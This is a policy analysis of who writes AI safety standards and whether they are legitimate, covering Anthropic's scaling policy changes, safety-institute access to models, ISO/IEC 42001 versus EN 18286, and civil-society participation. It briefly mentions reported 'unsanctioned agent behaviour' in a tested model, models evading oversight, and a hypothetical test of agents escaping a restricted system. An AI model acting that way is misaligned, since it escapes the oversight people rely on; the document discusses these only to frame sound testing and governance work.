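Anthropic's chief executive and the official responsible for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) propose changes to the policy. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. No government, customer or competitor has a vote. The changelog in the July edition lists five versions in less than five months, whereas revising an SC 42 standard would require new ballots of national bodies.

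Some of the changes made the policy stricter. According to Anthropic (2026), in April the trust gained the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and to approve the reviewers. Revising the policy quickly is useful when a new danger appears, but it gives outsiders little reason to rely on any particular promise.

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy damaged trust even among people who follow the company closely. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the person who led the rewrite defends the changes but concedes that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many informed outsiders think the company broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such promises by developers worthless.

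The law limits this freedom only slightly. In California, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. But Anthropic covers legal requirements in separate documents, and its *Voluntary Commitments* lists a "Frontier Compliance Framework" beside the scaling policy. The company can therefore loosen its voluntary scaling policy without changing the legally required document.

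### How institutes get access to models

AI safety institutes can test models before release mainly because developers agree to it. In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The British institute also relies on voluntary cooperation. The institute and the developer have to agree on how much time the testers have, whether they get a version without the usual safeguards, and what they may publish. Under a voluntary arrangement, the developer can refuse any of these terms and can release the model whatever the testers find.

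Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without letting the British institute test it, though it gave similar American organisations access. Anthropic had never excluded the institute before, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. OpenAI had just let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release.

Some British officials suspected that Anthropic had acted at the American government's request. Minval Politika reported that this was unconfirmed and that Anthropic had said it was working with Washington to widen access at home and abroad. Kelly (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that later that month the White House asked both companies to hold new models back from the British institute until the United States had tested them. If so, the institute depends on a foreign government as well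 as on the companies.

On 9 September, as news spread that Britain had missed out on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to an outside institute that had reviewed cybersecurity incidents at OpenAI (Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026)). The promise did not improve the British institute's access. An evaluator chosen by the company may be just as skilled as a government one, but it has no public duty to report its findings, and the company can end the arrangement. Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the Paris Call in November, which has no penalties.

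Anthropic's terms for outside reviewers of its risk reports are more detailed. Reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They receive an almost complete report within a week of the board receiving it and should publish their comments within 30 days. They may criticise the company but not reveal confidential information. A review is compulsory only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out important information. The terms give reviewers access to the company's reasoning but do not guarantee them a chance to test the model.

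### Should those who know most write the standards?

The argument for letting developers write the standards has four premises: developers know the most about frontier models, they cannot share that knowledge effectively, their interests align with safety, and public bodies would be slower.

Developers know the most about how their models work, but hospitals, employers and the public often know more about what the models do in practice. Developers' technical knowledge also has gaps. For example, Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

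Much of what developers know can be shared. They already publish system cards, and Anthropic plans to show outside reviewers nearly complete risk reports in confidence. Outsiders can also test models themselves, as the British institute did with Mythos 5 before publishing findings on what it called "unsanctioned agent behaviour". Some knowledge is harder to pass on because it consists of experience with many training runs, and some would help attackers if it became public. Much of the rest stays private because developers don't permit its release, and a government could compel them to disclose it. The premise therefore supports stronger disclosure laws at least as well as it supports private authorship.

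Safety partly serves developers' own interests, since a serious accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed that governments require developers to test their most capable models for catastrophic risks, use outside evaluators and disclose the results. A company that only wanted to avoid rules would be unlikely to propose them, but rules it already meets would burden its competitors more.

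The reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pause shows how competition can lead a company away from the safest course. Interests can also diverge in ordinary standards. ISO/IEC 42001, which had a Microsoft editor, treats risk as risk to the organisation, while the AI Act addresses risk to people's health, safety and rights.

The evidence that public bodies set standards more slowly comes largely from delays at private bodies. The AI Act standards are late, as Kroet (2025) reported in *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*, but private bodies with many industry experts are writing them. Companies also helped to cause a dispute that led to some of the delay. A JTC 21 expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that large technology companies had pushed for ISO/IEC 42001 as the AI Act's quality management standard, and the group says the dispute held up work on the standard for more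 than a year.

Independent experts wrote the EU's code of practice for a public authority, taking about eight months from first draft to final text. The code did not need a ballot of national bodies, so the time standard-setting takes is probably due more to reaching formal consensus than to public control. A developer working alone would still be faster, as Anthropic's five versions show.

Developers' expertise is therefore a strong reason to have them propose test methods, supply evidence and point out requirements that would not work. But knowing how a model behaves does not settle how much risk other people should accept, and developers profit from releasing their models, so their expertise is a weak reason to let them make that decision.

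## How the division of roles changes what standards say

A country, company or government has influenced a standard if the text would have been different without it. Three kinds of evidence can help to show this:

- successive drafts, which show when a requirement appeared, disappeared or became weaker;
- records of how a committee answered comments, which show who asked for a change and why others accepted or refused it;
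- two texts on the same subject from bodies with different members.

Comment records are the best evidence because they link a change to the body that wanted it. Outsiders rarely see them, and ETUC notes that all standards projects in progress are subject to confidentiality rules. Drafts are easier to obtain, but the reason for a change is harder to tell from them. A committee may delete a sentence because a powerful member objected or because it repeated another clause. Comparing two bodies is also difficult because they usually differ in purpose and deadlines as well as membership, so it's hard to know which difference mattered.

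The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the European standard on quality management for AI, was for organisations that provide AI systems. The final scope, which StandICT.eu reproduces, adds that the standard is "primarily intended" for those that provide high-risk systems. This narrows the stated audience, but neither version shows who wanted the change.

An editor's nationality is even weaker evidence of who shaped a standard. Editors have a duty to be neutral, may work for a foreign employer, and may have no control over much of the text. ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management standard, had an editor from Microsoft, but its business-centred definition of risk comes from the structure and core definitions that ISO uses in all its management system standards. The definition would probably have been the same under an editor from China or Brazil.

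### Two standards on managing AI

The best available comparison is between ISO/IEC 42001 and prEN 18286, the October 2025 draft of EN 18286. Both cover the duties of top management, staff competence, documentation and the correction of faults. The European draft copies one ISO clause on record-keeping exactly and marks several other clauses as modified versions of ISO/IEC 42001, giving the "regulatory purpose" as the reason for some of the changes.

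iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, which reproduces much of the ISO text, gives its definition of risk as the "effect of uncertainty". The effect can be good or bad, and a company has to look for anything that could help or hinder its objectives for AI. In prEN 18286, risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Harm means injury, damage to health, interference with people's fundamental rights, or damage to property or the environment. A competitor's cheaper product could therefore be a risk under ISO/IEC 42001 but not under the European draft.

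ISO/IEC 42001 covers risks to people as well as to the company. It requires a company to assess the possible consequences for individuals and societies, and allows it to use the definition of risk from product safety, which is about harm. The larger difference between the two standards is how much the company may decide for itself.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | prEN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must apply it to claim conformity | Any organisation that provides or uses AI | Providers of AI systems |
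| Main aim | Responsible use of AI in pursuit of the organisation's objectives | Compliance with the AI Act |
| Acceptable risk | The organisation sets its own criteria | The provider must meet the legal requirements |
| Choice of measures | May leave out listed controls if it gives reasons | May choose the method, but must cover every requirement that applies |
| Effects on people | Must assess them | Must manage risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
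| Contact with authorities | Depends on the law that applies | Must have procedures for reporting serious incidents and answering requests |

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and finds that the software ranks older people too low. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company assesses the consequences for applicants, compares the risk with its own criteria and chooses controls. It can leave out a control from the standard's list if it explains why, and its own management approves whatever risk remains. The company must commit to meeting applicable requirements, including discrimination law, but the standard doesn't set out what that law requires.

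Under the European draft, the company must identify the legal requirements, turn them into testable features, and keep evidence that the system meets them. If the software presents a risk, the company must inform the market surveillance authority (the public body that checks products on sale) and describe what it has done to correct the fault. If the ranking breaches duties that protect fundamental rights, the breach may also count as a serious incident, which the company must report.

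The European draft is less strict about matters not listed in Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. Providers "should consider" consulting people about fundamental rights. One example calls it "essential" to consult workers about recruitment software, but examples do not create duties. The draft also recommends, but does not require, measures to reduce environmental harm. A confidential channel for reporting concerns, adapted from ISO guidance, is optional. Data management, incident reporting and communication with authorities, which Article 17 does list, are compulsory in the draft.

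### Why the EU did not simply adopt the ISO text

That pattern suggests the Commission's request shaped the draft. The request required the standard to cover Article 17 comprehensively. The annex that links the draft to the Act marks only one paragraph of the article as not covered, the one that adjusts the duties to a provider's size.

According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the EU's AI Office said in May 2024 that ISO/IEC 42001 was not fully aligned with the final Act. Work on a separate standard was approved that October. Smith writes that a standard for the Act could not let a provider make arbitrary decisions, such as picking controls from the list in ISO/IEC 42001. This is a practitioner's account, but the two texts support it.

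SC 42 finished its standard in December 2023, six months before the EU adopted the Act, so it could not have followed the Act's final wording. A later revision could have closed some of the gaps between the two, but probably not all. Lewis, Lasek-Markey and colleagues explain in *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) that ISO, IEC, CEN and CENELEC keep legal compliance out of their standards to avoid creating barriers to trade. European drafters normally deal with the law only in the annex, but prEN 18286 defines quality as compliance with the AI Act. Few of SC 42's members outside Europe would have had a reason to accept that definition in an international standard.

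The other possible explanation is that different people wrote the two texts. JTC 21 has 17 partner and liaison organisations that can comment on drafts, including the trade union confederation ETUC, the equality network Equinet and the consumer body ANEC. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports that ANEC and its experts contributed to the European standard from the beginning. These groups would probably want the advice on consulting workers and other affected people, and BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* lists consultation on fundamental rights among the subjects of the final text. Without the comment records, nobody outside the committee can tell whether these groups secured that advice, which is a recommendation rather than a requirement.

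Europe's later adoption of the ISO text provides a better test because the same group handled both standards. DIN (2026) lists a German edition of EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026, which is for general use, and names JTC 21's working group 2 as the European group responsible. That group also wrote EN 18286 for the Act. ETUC reports that the group agreed unanimously on the draft of EN 18286 in October 2025, despite a long dispute over the use of ISO/IEC 42001. The comparison isn't perfect, since processing a finished text takes much less agreement than writing one, but the Commission's request still explains the difference between the standards better than the membership does.

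European and international work can proceed together even when the Commission has requested a standard, as happened with logging. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that in spring 2026 the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, reached the final draft stage and a related European text, prEN 18229-1, went to Enquiry. Engineers in Japan and Germany can use much the same method to record a system's errors, but they have less need for the same rules on which authority to inform.

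### Did Europe take up a Chinese-led standard?

Chinese officials claim influence in the opposite direction. Fan Kefeng, vice-president of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, said in November 2026 that "relevant EU bodies" had adopted ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality standard that China says it led. He said they were using it as an important technical reference for assessing whether AI complies with the rules. Fu, who reported the claim, does not name any European body or document.

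The claim could mean several things. If it means the standard gives companies a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, it is wrong, because only EN 18286 was known to do so by early December 2026.

A European standard might also recommend ISO/IEC 5259-4 to its users. The October 2025 draft of EN 18286 would be a natural place to do so, because it has a clause on data management and an annex on related standards. For data, the annex lists two European drafts, prEN 18284 on datasets and prEN 18283 on bias, but not ISO/IEC 5259-4. JTC 21 was still writing both drafts in November 2025, so the final versions could still cite ISO/IEC 5259-4.

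Finally, a European test laboratory or certifier may consult the standard when it assesses a company's data. This use could fairly count as "technical reference" and would leave little public trace. This weaker version of the claim is plausible but unconfirmed.

Even a clear European citation would show only that the standard was useful. To show that Chinese leadership changed its content, a researcher would need China's first draft, the published text and the comments made between the two. Several parts of the same series had editors from other countries, so some of the ideas in part 4 may have come from those editors.

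### China's proposal on generative AI risks

China's market regulator, SAMR, also points to a guideline on the risks of generative AI, such as deepfakes and the "poisoning" of models, in which someone corrupts a model through its training data. According to Xinhua, SAMR calls the guideline the first international standards proposal on governing generative AI and says China developed it with "multiple countries". Xinhua does not name the countries or give the project's number or stage.

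The closest match in SC 42 is a planned Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, though only the title suggests the match. ETUC listed it in November 2025 as a newly approved project in working group 3, on trustworthiness, and it had become a committee draft by June 2026. If this is China's proposal, it has passed the ballot on new work, so at least five countries promised experts. They may be the unnamed partners, but a country can promise an expert without sponsoring the proposal.

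China may therefore have put a subject on the agenda, but it is too early to tell whether it has influenced the guidance. The working group has an Irish convenor, and every national body can comment on the draft. Once the text is public, researchers could compare it with China's domestic rules on generative AI and with American and European guidance. Measures that the final text shares only with the Chinese rules would be good evidence of Chinese influence, especially if China's first draft also contained them.

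### Facial recognition at the ITU

People easily mistake a proposed standard for an adopted one, as an older case shows. In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were proposing standards for facial recognition and video surveillance at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). Companies can submit proposals to the ITU's study groups themselves, so these companies had more direct access to the drafting than they would have had in ISO.

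The newspaper also reported that developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy. This made the proposals important, because a surveillance company that helps write a standard may find it easier to sell its products to governments that adopt it. But this general practice does not show that any government adopted these particular proposals.

The 2019 report came out while the proposals were still under discussion, so it shows what the companies wanted, not what the ITU approved. Establishing the outcome would require comparing each proposal with the wording of the Recommendation that followed, then looking for that Recommendation in national laws and purchasing contracts. A government's purchase of Chinese cameras is weak evidence of a standard's influence, since the government may have chosen them for their price. Claims that China wrote the world's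 rules for facial recognition go well beyond what the report can support.

### What no formal standard covers

The division of roles also affects which standards don't get written. SC 42 and JTC 21 have some projects that touch on the safety of frontier models, though most are more general. The table uses the projects ETUC listed in November 2025. Titles are an imperfect guide, because a draft may cover more than its title suggests.

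| Safety matter | Closest formal project | What the title leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous abilities, such as help with weapons | ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, on red teaming | Which abilities to test, and what result is too dangerous |
| Serious incidents | ISO/IEC 25870, on reporting AI incidents | Whether it covers incidents inside a developer before release |
| Loss of human control | ISO/IEC 42105, on human oversight | How to test whether a model evades oversight |
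| Theft of model weights | None specific to model weights | How well a developer should protect them |
| Decisions to delay or stop a release | None | Who decides, and on what evidence |

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. A standard for it could help two laboratories work in similar ways, but they could still test for different dangers and disagree about how much danger is acceptable. SC 42 also planned to add terms for AI agents to its vocabulary standard. Shared terms would make later standards easier to write, though they would not make an agent safer.

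### Why the gap exists

Missing countries are the weakest explanation for SC 42's lack of expertise on dangerous AI abilities. The United States, China and the United Kingdom, which know the most about frontier models, already vote in the committee. Wider participation by poorer countries would help with other problems, such as the shortage of tests in other languages, but few of them could supply this expertise. The absence of particular people matters more, because the AI safety institutes have no collective role in the committee.

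Developers' reluctance to share information explains part of the gap. A committee can't write a good test for an ability that only a few companies have seen, and those companies have commercial and security reasons to keep details private. But developers can't stop a national body from proposing a project. If their opposition were the main cause, there would probably be proposals on frontier safety that companies had helped to defeat. None of the six proposals that SC 42 considered in Versailles in 2024 was about dangerous abilities.

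Immature science better explains why standards lack tests and thresholds. The institutes' scores still vary with small differences in method, and Anthropic has not yet settled its own tests for danger. A formal standard that fixed a pass mark now might give false assurance for years. The problem also affects more ordinary AI. Smith says the AI Act standards were delayed partly because some were requested in areas with "no existing state of the art".

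Those delayed European standards also show the limits of this explanation. Immature science delayed JTC 21's work on difficult subjects but did not stop it from starting, and the committee kept going because the Commission had asked for the standards and the law needed them. Nor does immature science explain why nobody has begun a standard on simpler matters, such as how a developer should protect model weights. A committee could build that standard on ISO/IEC 27001, which companies already use to manage information security, though some members may think the existing standard is enough.

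No government has asked for standards on these simpler subjects. The Commission's request covers high-risk systems, not general-purpose models, and it leaves less room for other work. ETUC reports that on 30 September 2025 the technical board of CEN and CENELEC postponed any new AI proposal not directly linked to the request until the committee had dealt with the public comments on the requested standards. A European member that wanted a frontier safety standard would have had to wait, regardless of the quality of its draft.

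Immature science best explains why there are no agreed danger thresholds, and developers' secrecy slows the research that could produce them. For procedures such as protecting model weights or recording a decision to release a model, the greater obstacle is probably that no one has requested a standard. A government could test this by commissioning one. If a committee finished it in about three years, as one did with EN 18286, that would show that immature science was not the main obstacle to standards for these procedures.

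## Whether the resulting standards are legitimate

A standard is legitimate if the people it affects, including those who wanted a different text, have good reason to accept it, whether or not they do. Hennessy and Mügge use a definition based on acceptance, in which a body has authority when the relevant audiences see its decisions as "worthy of respect". But a company may follow a bad standard because its customers insist, or ignore a good one because it costs too much.

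### Input, process and output

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two reasons for accepting a decision. A decision has input legitimacy when the people subject to it participate and it reflects what they want, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems. He linked the two to Abraham Lincoln's phrases "by the people" and "for the people", respectively.

In 2013 Vivien Schmidt added "throughput" or process legitimacy, which depends on how competently, openly and accountably a body turns people's demands into decisions. For a standard on testing recruitment software for bias, the three kinds raise different questions:

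- input: did job applicants, trade unions and employers have a say?
- process: could they read the drafts, and did the committee answer their comments?
- output: does the test find software that ranks people unfairly?

Schmidt argued that good results can make up for limited participation, and wide participation for modest results. A good process can't make up for a decision that nobody wanted and that doesn't work, but a biased or secretive process can make people doubt both the participation and the results.

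### The WTO's six principles

The WTO has its own list of what a good international standard requires. Its committee on technical barriers to trade agreed on six principles in 2000:

- Transparency: interested parties get early notice of the work, access to essential information and time to comment.
- Openness: the relevant bodies of all WTO members can join and take part at every stage.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region, and tries to reconcile conflicting views.
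- Effectiveness and relevance: the standard meets regulatory and market needs, keeps up with science and does not distort competition.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating each other's work.
- Development: standards bodies help developing countries to take part effectively.

*The International Organization for Standardization* (Bijlmakers, 2023), a history based partly on interviews with current and former ISO officials, reports that ISO has pledged to align its procedures with these principles. JTC 21 is a regional committee, so the principles do not strictly apply to it, but CEN and CENELEC endorsed openness and transparency in guidelines they agreed with the European Commission in 2003. The Network does not claim to be a standards body. The principles are still useful for comparing all three.

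| Principle | SC 42 | JTC 21 | The Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Public work programme, confidential working papers | Public comment on each draft, confidential minutes | Published methods and results, drafting mainly among members |
| Openness | Any country can join | European national bodies only | Ten members |
| Impartiality and consensus | Strong formal rules, few active drafters | Strong formal rules, undisclosed employers | Consensus among ten, based on an American draft |
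| Effectiveness and relevance | Useful for management, little on frontier models | Fits the AI Act, but late | Useful for frontier testing, no pass marks |
| Coherence | Many liaisons, some overlap with JTC 21 | Shares projects with ISO and IEC, but wrote its own management standard | Overlaps with SC 42's testing work |
| Development | Training and travel support through ISO | Not part of its purpose | One developing country, Kenya |

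SC 42 does best on openness, which has legal consequences. In *US – Tuna II* (2012), a dispute over "dolphin-safe" labels, the WTO's Appellate Body used the principles in ruling that a group of countries was not an international standardising body, because new members could join only by invitation. The Network has a similar weakness. Governments probably have no duty under WTO law to base their technical regulations on the Network's guidance unless a body such as SC 42 adopts it.

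The principles are much more about countries than people. A committee could satisfy the openness principle by admitting every national standards body, even if no patient, worker or consumer group ever attended and most poorer countries joined but never sent anyone.

### The argument from consent

Critics of international standard-setting often argue as follows:

1. A standard with public effects has authority over people only if they, or someone who represents them, agreed to it or had a real say in it.
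2. Developing countries and civil society groups have had little say in AI standards and have seldom agreed to them.
3. AI standards therefore lack authority over the people whom those countries and groups represent.

One objection is that standards are voluntary, so nobody needs to agree to them in advance. A company that dislikes ISO/IEC 42001 can ignore it. Bijlmakers reports that ISO does not see itself as making rules, though she points out that its standards affect how companies manage their social and environmental effects.

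Companies may be free to choose which standards they follow, but the people their systems affect usually are not. A job applicant, for example, cannot choose which standard an employer's software follows. People who did not choose a standard should have more say in it the more it affects them. The objection that standards are voluntary works well for a vocabulary standard that no law mentions, since it has little effect on outsiders, but badly for one that creates a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

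Technical quality might also justify a standard without anyone's consent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by deciding for themselves. Most people had no say in how electrical plugs are designed, but they have good reason to follow a standard that prevents electric shocks.

This is a strong defence when people want the same thing and experts know how to achieve it, but neither is always true in AI. Engineers can measure how often a credit-scoring system wrongly rejects applicants, but they can't determine from that measurement how many wrong rejections are acceptable, or whether approving loans that people can't repay would be worse. Experts also miss problems outside their own experience. Evaluators working only in English, for example, would not have discovered the weaknesses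 that the Network found by testing in other languages. Participation can therefore improve the output as well as the input.

Requiring consent can also go too far. AI affects nearly everyone, so if every affected group had to agree, any one of them could block any standard. A weaker requirement, that affected people have a chance to object and receive a reasoned answer, avoids this problem. It is also closer to what standards bodies already promise.

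Defenders of ISO can answer the second premise by saying that every country may join and has an equal vote. ISO has also tried for decades to make joining easier. Bijlmakers reports that it created a committee on developing countries' needs in 1961, introduced cheaper classes of membership in 1964 and 1992, and began a programme of training and travel support in 1985. In 2003 ISO introduced "twinning", which lets a richer and a poorer country share the leadership of a committee or working group.

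These measures have not closed the gap that the World Bank's survey found between rich and poor countries. Some poorer countries may have sensibly chosen to use their experts elsewhere, and a country that stays away by choice has a weaker complaint than one that cannot afford to go. ISO created its cheaper membership classes mainly to keep countries informed without charging them the full cost, so these classes can also give members less influence.

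"Developing countries" is too broad a category, however, because the premise is much more plausible for low-income countries than for India or China, which both have influence in SC 42. Voting by country also doesn't give each person an equal say, since Luxembourg's vote counts as much as India's. And a government standards body may not represent consumers or workers at all.

Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong, because a country can accept a standard after others have written it. If a national body consults the public before adopting an ISO text, and can later amend or withdraw it, the country has some say in whether the standard applies at home. But a small exporter has no such say when its foreign customers demand a certificate.

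A standard arguably has less authority over people who had no say in it, particularly when it sets how much risk they must bear. They may still have good reason to follow its definitions or its method for recording errors.

### Civil society's rights in Europe

European law gives civil society more formal rights than ISO and IEC do. Regulation 1025/2012, the EU law on standardisation, requires CEN and CENELEC to encourage and facilitate the participation of affected groups, including in technical discussions and in commenting on drafts. It provides for four kinds of EU-funded organisation, and one of each kind follows JTC 21:

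| Organisation | Represents | Average EU grants a year | Role in JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Experts in every working group |
| ECOS | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Leads the task group on inclusiveness |
| Small Business Standards | Small businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes working group 2 |

These figures come from the European Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman in February 2026. Other groups active in the committee include the children's rights organisation 5Rights and the non-profit Algorithm Audit.

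Only the members of CEN and CENELEC vote on the final text, so none of the four organisations has a vote. A national body can threaten to vote against a draft unless the working group fixes a problem, whereas ANEC has to persuade a national body to make that threat. A group that keeps objecting can delay a text, but the committee may go ahead without its agreement.

The grants also cover all European standardisation, from toys to machinery, so only part of the money can go to AI. ETUC's average grant is less than four times what some small AI companies expected to spend each year on compliance staff. The grants allow the groups to participate but make them partly dependent on the Commission, whose requests and decisions they may need to criticise.

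Time can matter as much as money. A Commission evaluation in 2025 found that these organisations still struggled with long projects, high costs, the way standards bodies are run and a shortage of people with the right skills. A group that can afford only one expert has to choose between meetings, and it may miss the one where others drop its proposal. Fast-track procedures, such as those CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025, make this worse by leaving fewer chances to raise a point again.

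Groups can also influence a standard without voting on it. Small Business Standards, for example, runs the working group that wrote EN 18286. Ingvarson found that experienced members have an advantage, so most civil society groups would probably gain more from keeping one expert in the meetings for years than from a vote on a finished text.

### Two rulings on harmonised standards

The legal status of harmonised standards strengthens the case for openness. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), an Irish builder had sued the supplier of stone that swelled beneath a Dublin youth centre and damaged the building. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such stone.

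The Court held that it could. A private body had written the standard, but it did so at the Commission's request and to carry out an EU law. The standard became part of EU law once the Commission published a reference to it in the Official Journal. The ruling did not make the standard compulsory.

The Commission accepts that the ruling requires it to monitor the work of standards bodies in detail and to check their final drafts. It has since issued new guidance for its staff and moved the references from the Official Journal's information series to its legislation series. According to Arthur Cox, it adopted a formal implementing decision for EN 18286.

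Hennessy and Mügge warn that the EU could damage the legitimacy of European standardisation by interfering too much. The Commission's monitoring makes the process more accountable when it only checks that a draft meets the law, but if the Commission also presses experts to accept its preferred technical solution, their agreement means less.

*Public.Resource.Org* (2024) concerned access to finished standards. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three on toy safety and one on nickel. The Commission refused, mainly to protect the standards bodies' copyright, and the EU's lower court upheld the refusal. The Court of Justice overturned that judgment, holding that there was an overriding public interest in disclosure because people must be able to know the law. It did not decide whether copyright can protect such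 standards.

The ruling first mattered for AI on 14 October 2026, when EN 18286 gained legal effect. The Commission says it must disclose standards that have become part of EU law, so anyone should now be able to obtain EN 18286 on request. ISO and IEC can still charge for ISO/IEC 42001, which is not part of EU law.

On 6 October the Commission had proposed a new Standardisation Regulation that would go further. Gândul's *UE vrea să taie 300 milioane de euro pe an* reports that it would increase participation by researchers, civil society and public authorities and put about 3,650 harmonised standards online free of charge. Free access to a finished standard would not show how the committee reached it. The Commission also wants to cut the average time for developing a European standard from six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Including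 more participants may make it harder to finish sooner. The European Parliament and the Council still have to consider the proposal.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, looked into how committees reach their texts. In May 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group that had studied JTC 21's membership, asked the Commission for the experts' affiliations and the agendas and minutes of working group 2. It complained to the Ombudsman on 16 July, and she opened an inquiry on 26 September, according to the Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2025).

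The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, require consultants to name their clients, open the minutes and working documents to the public, and improve the balance of interests. It argued that both court rulings supported these demands.

The Commission replied on 12 February 2026 with three main arguments:

- It did not hold the documents. CEN and CENELEC keep them on their own platform, which records the national body that appointed each expert but no other affiliation.
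- A draft has no legal effect until the Commission lists it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts or minutes.
- Disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

The Commission's argument that it does not hold the papers is weak. Five officials in the AI Office unit that follows the committee can open the committee's folders on the platform, so the Commission can apparently consult them. The Commission could also ask CEN and CENELEC to start recording experts' employers.

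The legal argument is stronger. On 30 April the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, acknowledged in a letter to the Commission's president (*Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*) that the Court had not decided whether the public interest also requires access to minutes and lists of participants. But the fact that a draft is not yet law is a poor reason for secrecy, because people can influence a text only before it is final. Anyone can comment during the public enquiry, as the Commission points out, but by then the experts have made most of their choices, and commenters can't see which alternatives the experts rejected or why.

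A better reason for confidentiality than protecting sales is that experts may speak more freely, and concede a point against their employer's interest, if nobody can quote them. The committee's code of conduct therefore forbids participants from revealing who said what. CEN and CENELEC could keep that rule and still publish a list of experts with their employers, and a summary of the main objections and the replies. Neither would reveal individual remarks or give away a text that the organisations want to sell.

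Hennessy and Mügge cite research suggesting that lawmakers sometimes value standards bodies because these bodies can settle sensitive issues away from public scrutiny. Settling issues this way weakens the claim that the public has accepted the resulting standards.

Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, asked to meet the Commission by mid-June to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to make the standards bodies more transparent. On 27 November 2026 she announced that she had asked the Commission to ensure greater transparency in the bodies' work on AI. An ombudsman can publicly press the Commission to act but cannot order it to. The request came six weeks after EN 18286 gained legal effect, but early enough to affect standards that JTC 21 was still writing.

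### The AI for Good Global Commission

A similar dispute arose at the United Nations in July 2026, when the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission in Geneva. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the commission has more than 40 members, including heads of state, UN leaders and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and ZTE, but none from civil society or academia. The American and Chinese governments are also absent.

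An open letter to the ITU's secretary-general, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, objected to states and companies shaping AI governance alone. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed it, argued that civil society organisations are the first to hear from people harmed by AI because they work with vulnerable groups. Her argument concerns results as well as participation, since without these organisations the commission may learn about failures too late.

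The commission's task is to widen access to AI, build trust and narrow digital divides, and the ITU modelled it on a broadband commission from 2010. It can't make rules, so the exclusion does less direct harm than it would in a committee that writes harmonised standards. But the commission's members can draw attention and money to some problems and away from others, and a body meant to build trust has a particular reason to include its critics. Companies' separate seats would still need a justification even if, as governments could argue, they already represent their citizens.

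The ITU's standards work at the summit may matter more. In March 2025 the ITU adopted F.748.44, a standard for benchmarking foundation models, the general-purpose models that other AI products rely on. Stokel-Walker reports that a state-backed Chinese institute leads the effort to turn it into a testing system that supporters describe as global public infrastructure. The summit also launched groups on AI in robots and on verifying the identity of AI agents. A civil society organization with one expert to spare could probably have more influence by sending that person to one of these groups than by winning a seat on the commission.

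### A fast standard by a few experts

Suppose eight experts from three AI institutes spend ten weeks writing a test of whether an AI agent can break out of a restricted computer system. They consult only two developers. Other laboratories then find that the test works well. A committee following ISO's normal procedure might have taken three years, during which companies would have released many more models.

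The test has very little input legitimacy, but good output can make up for limited participation here, because most people would want a reliable way to detect this ability and few outside the field could improve the method. The experts could not have claimed this when they published the test, because nobody yet knew whether it worked. Until other laboratories had checked it, people could rely only on the experts' reputations.

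Process therefore matters more when few people take part. The experts should publish their reasons and conflicts of interest, invite outsiders to test the method, and set a date when it expires unless a wider group renews it. If parts of the method are too dangerous to publish, independent evaluators could check them in confidence.

If the experts added a pass mark, such as allowing release when an agent escapes in fewer than one in a hundred attempts, they would need much wider support, because they would be deciding how much risk everyone else bears. A government could use the test immediately and set the pass mark itself, in a way that voters and courts can challenge.

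### A popular standard that powerful states reject

Suppose that SC 42 votes on a standard requiring independent tests before the release of a frontier model. All 49 participating members vote, and no observing members do. The United States, China, Britain and France, the four states that are home to leading developers and did not sign the Call for Control at its launch, vote against. The other 45 vote for it, and the draft passes with 92 percent in favour and 8 percent against.

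The standard has broad support and went through a fair procedure, but it may change little. The four governments can leave it out of their laws, and their developers can ignore it unless customers or other governments demand compliance. Someone who cares mainly about results might say that a standard without the support of the most important companies has failed.

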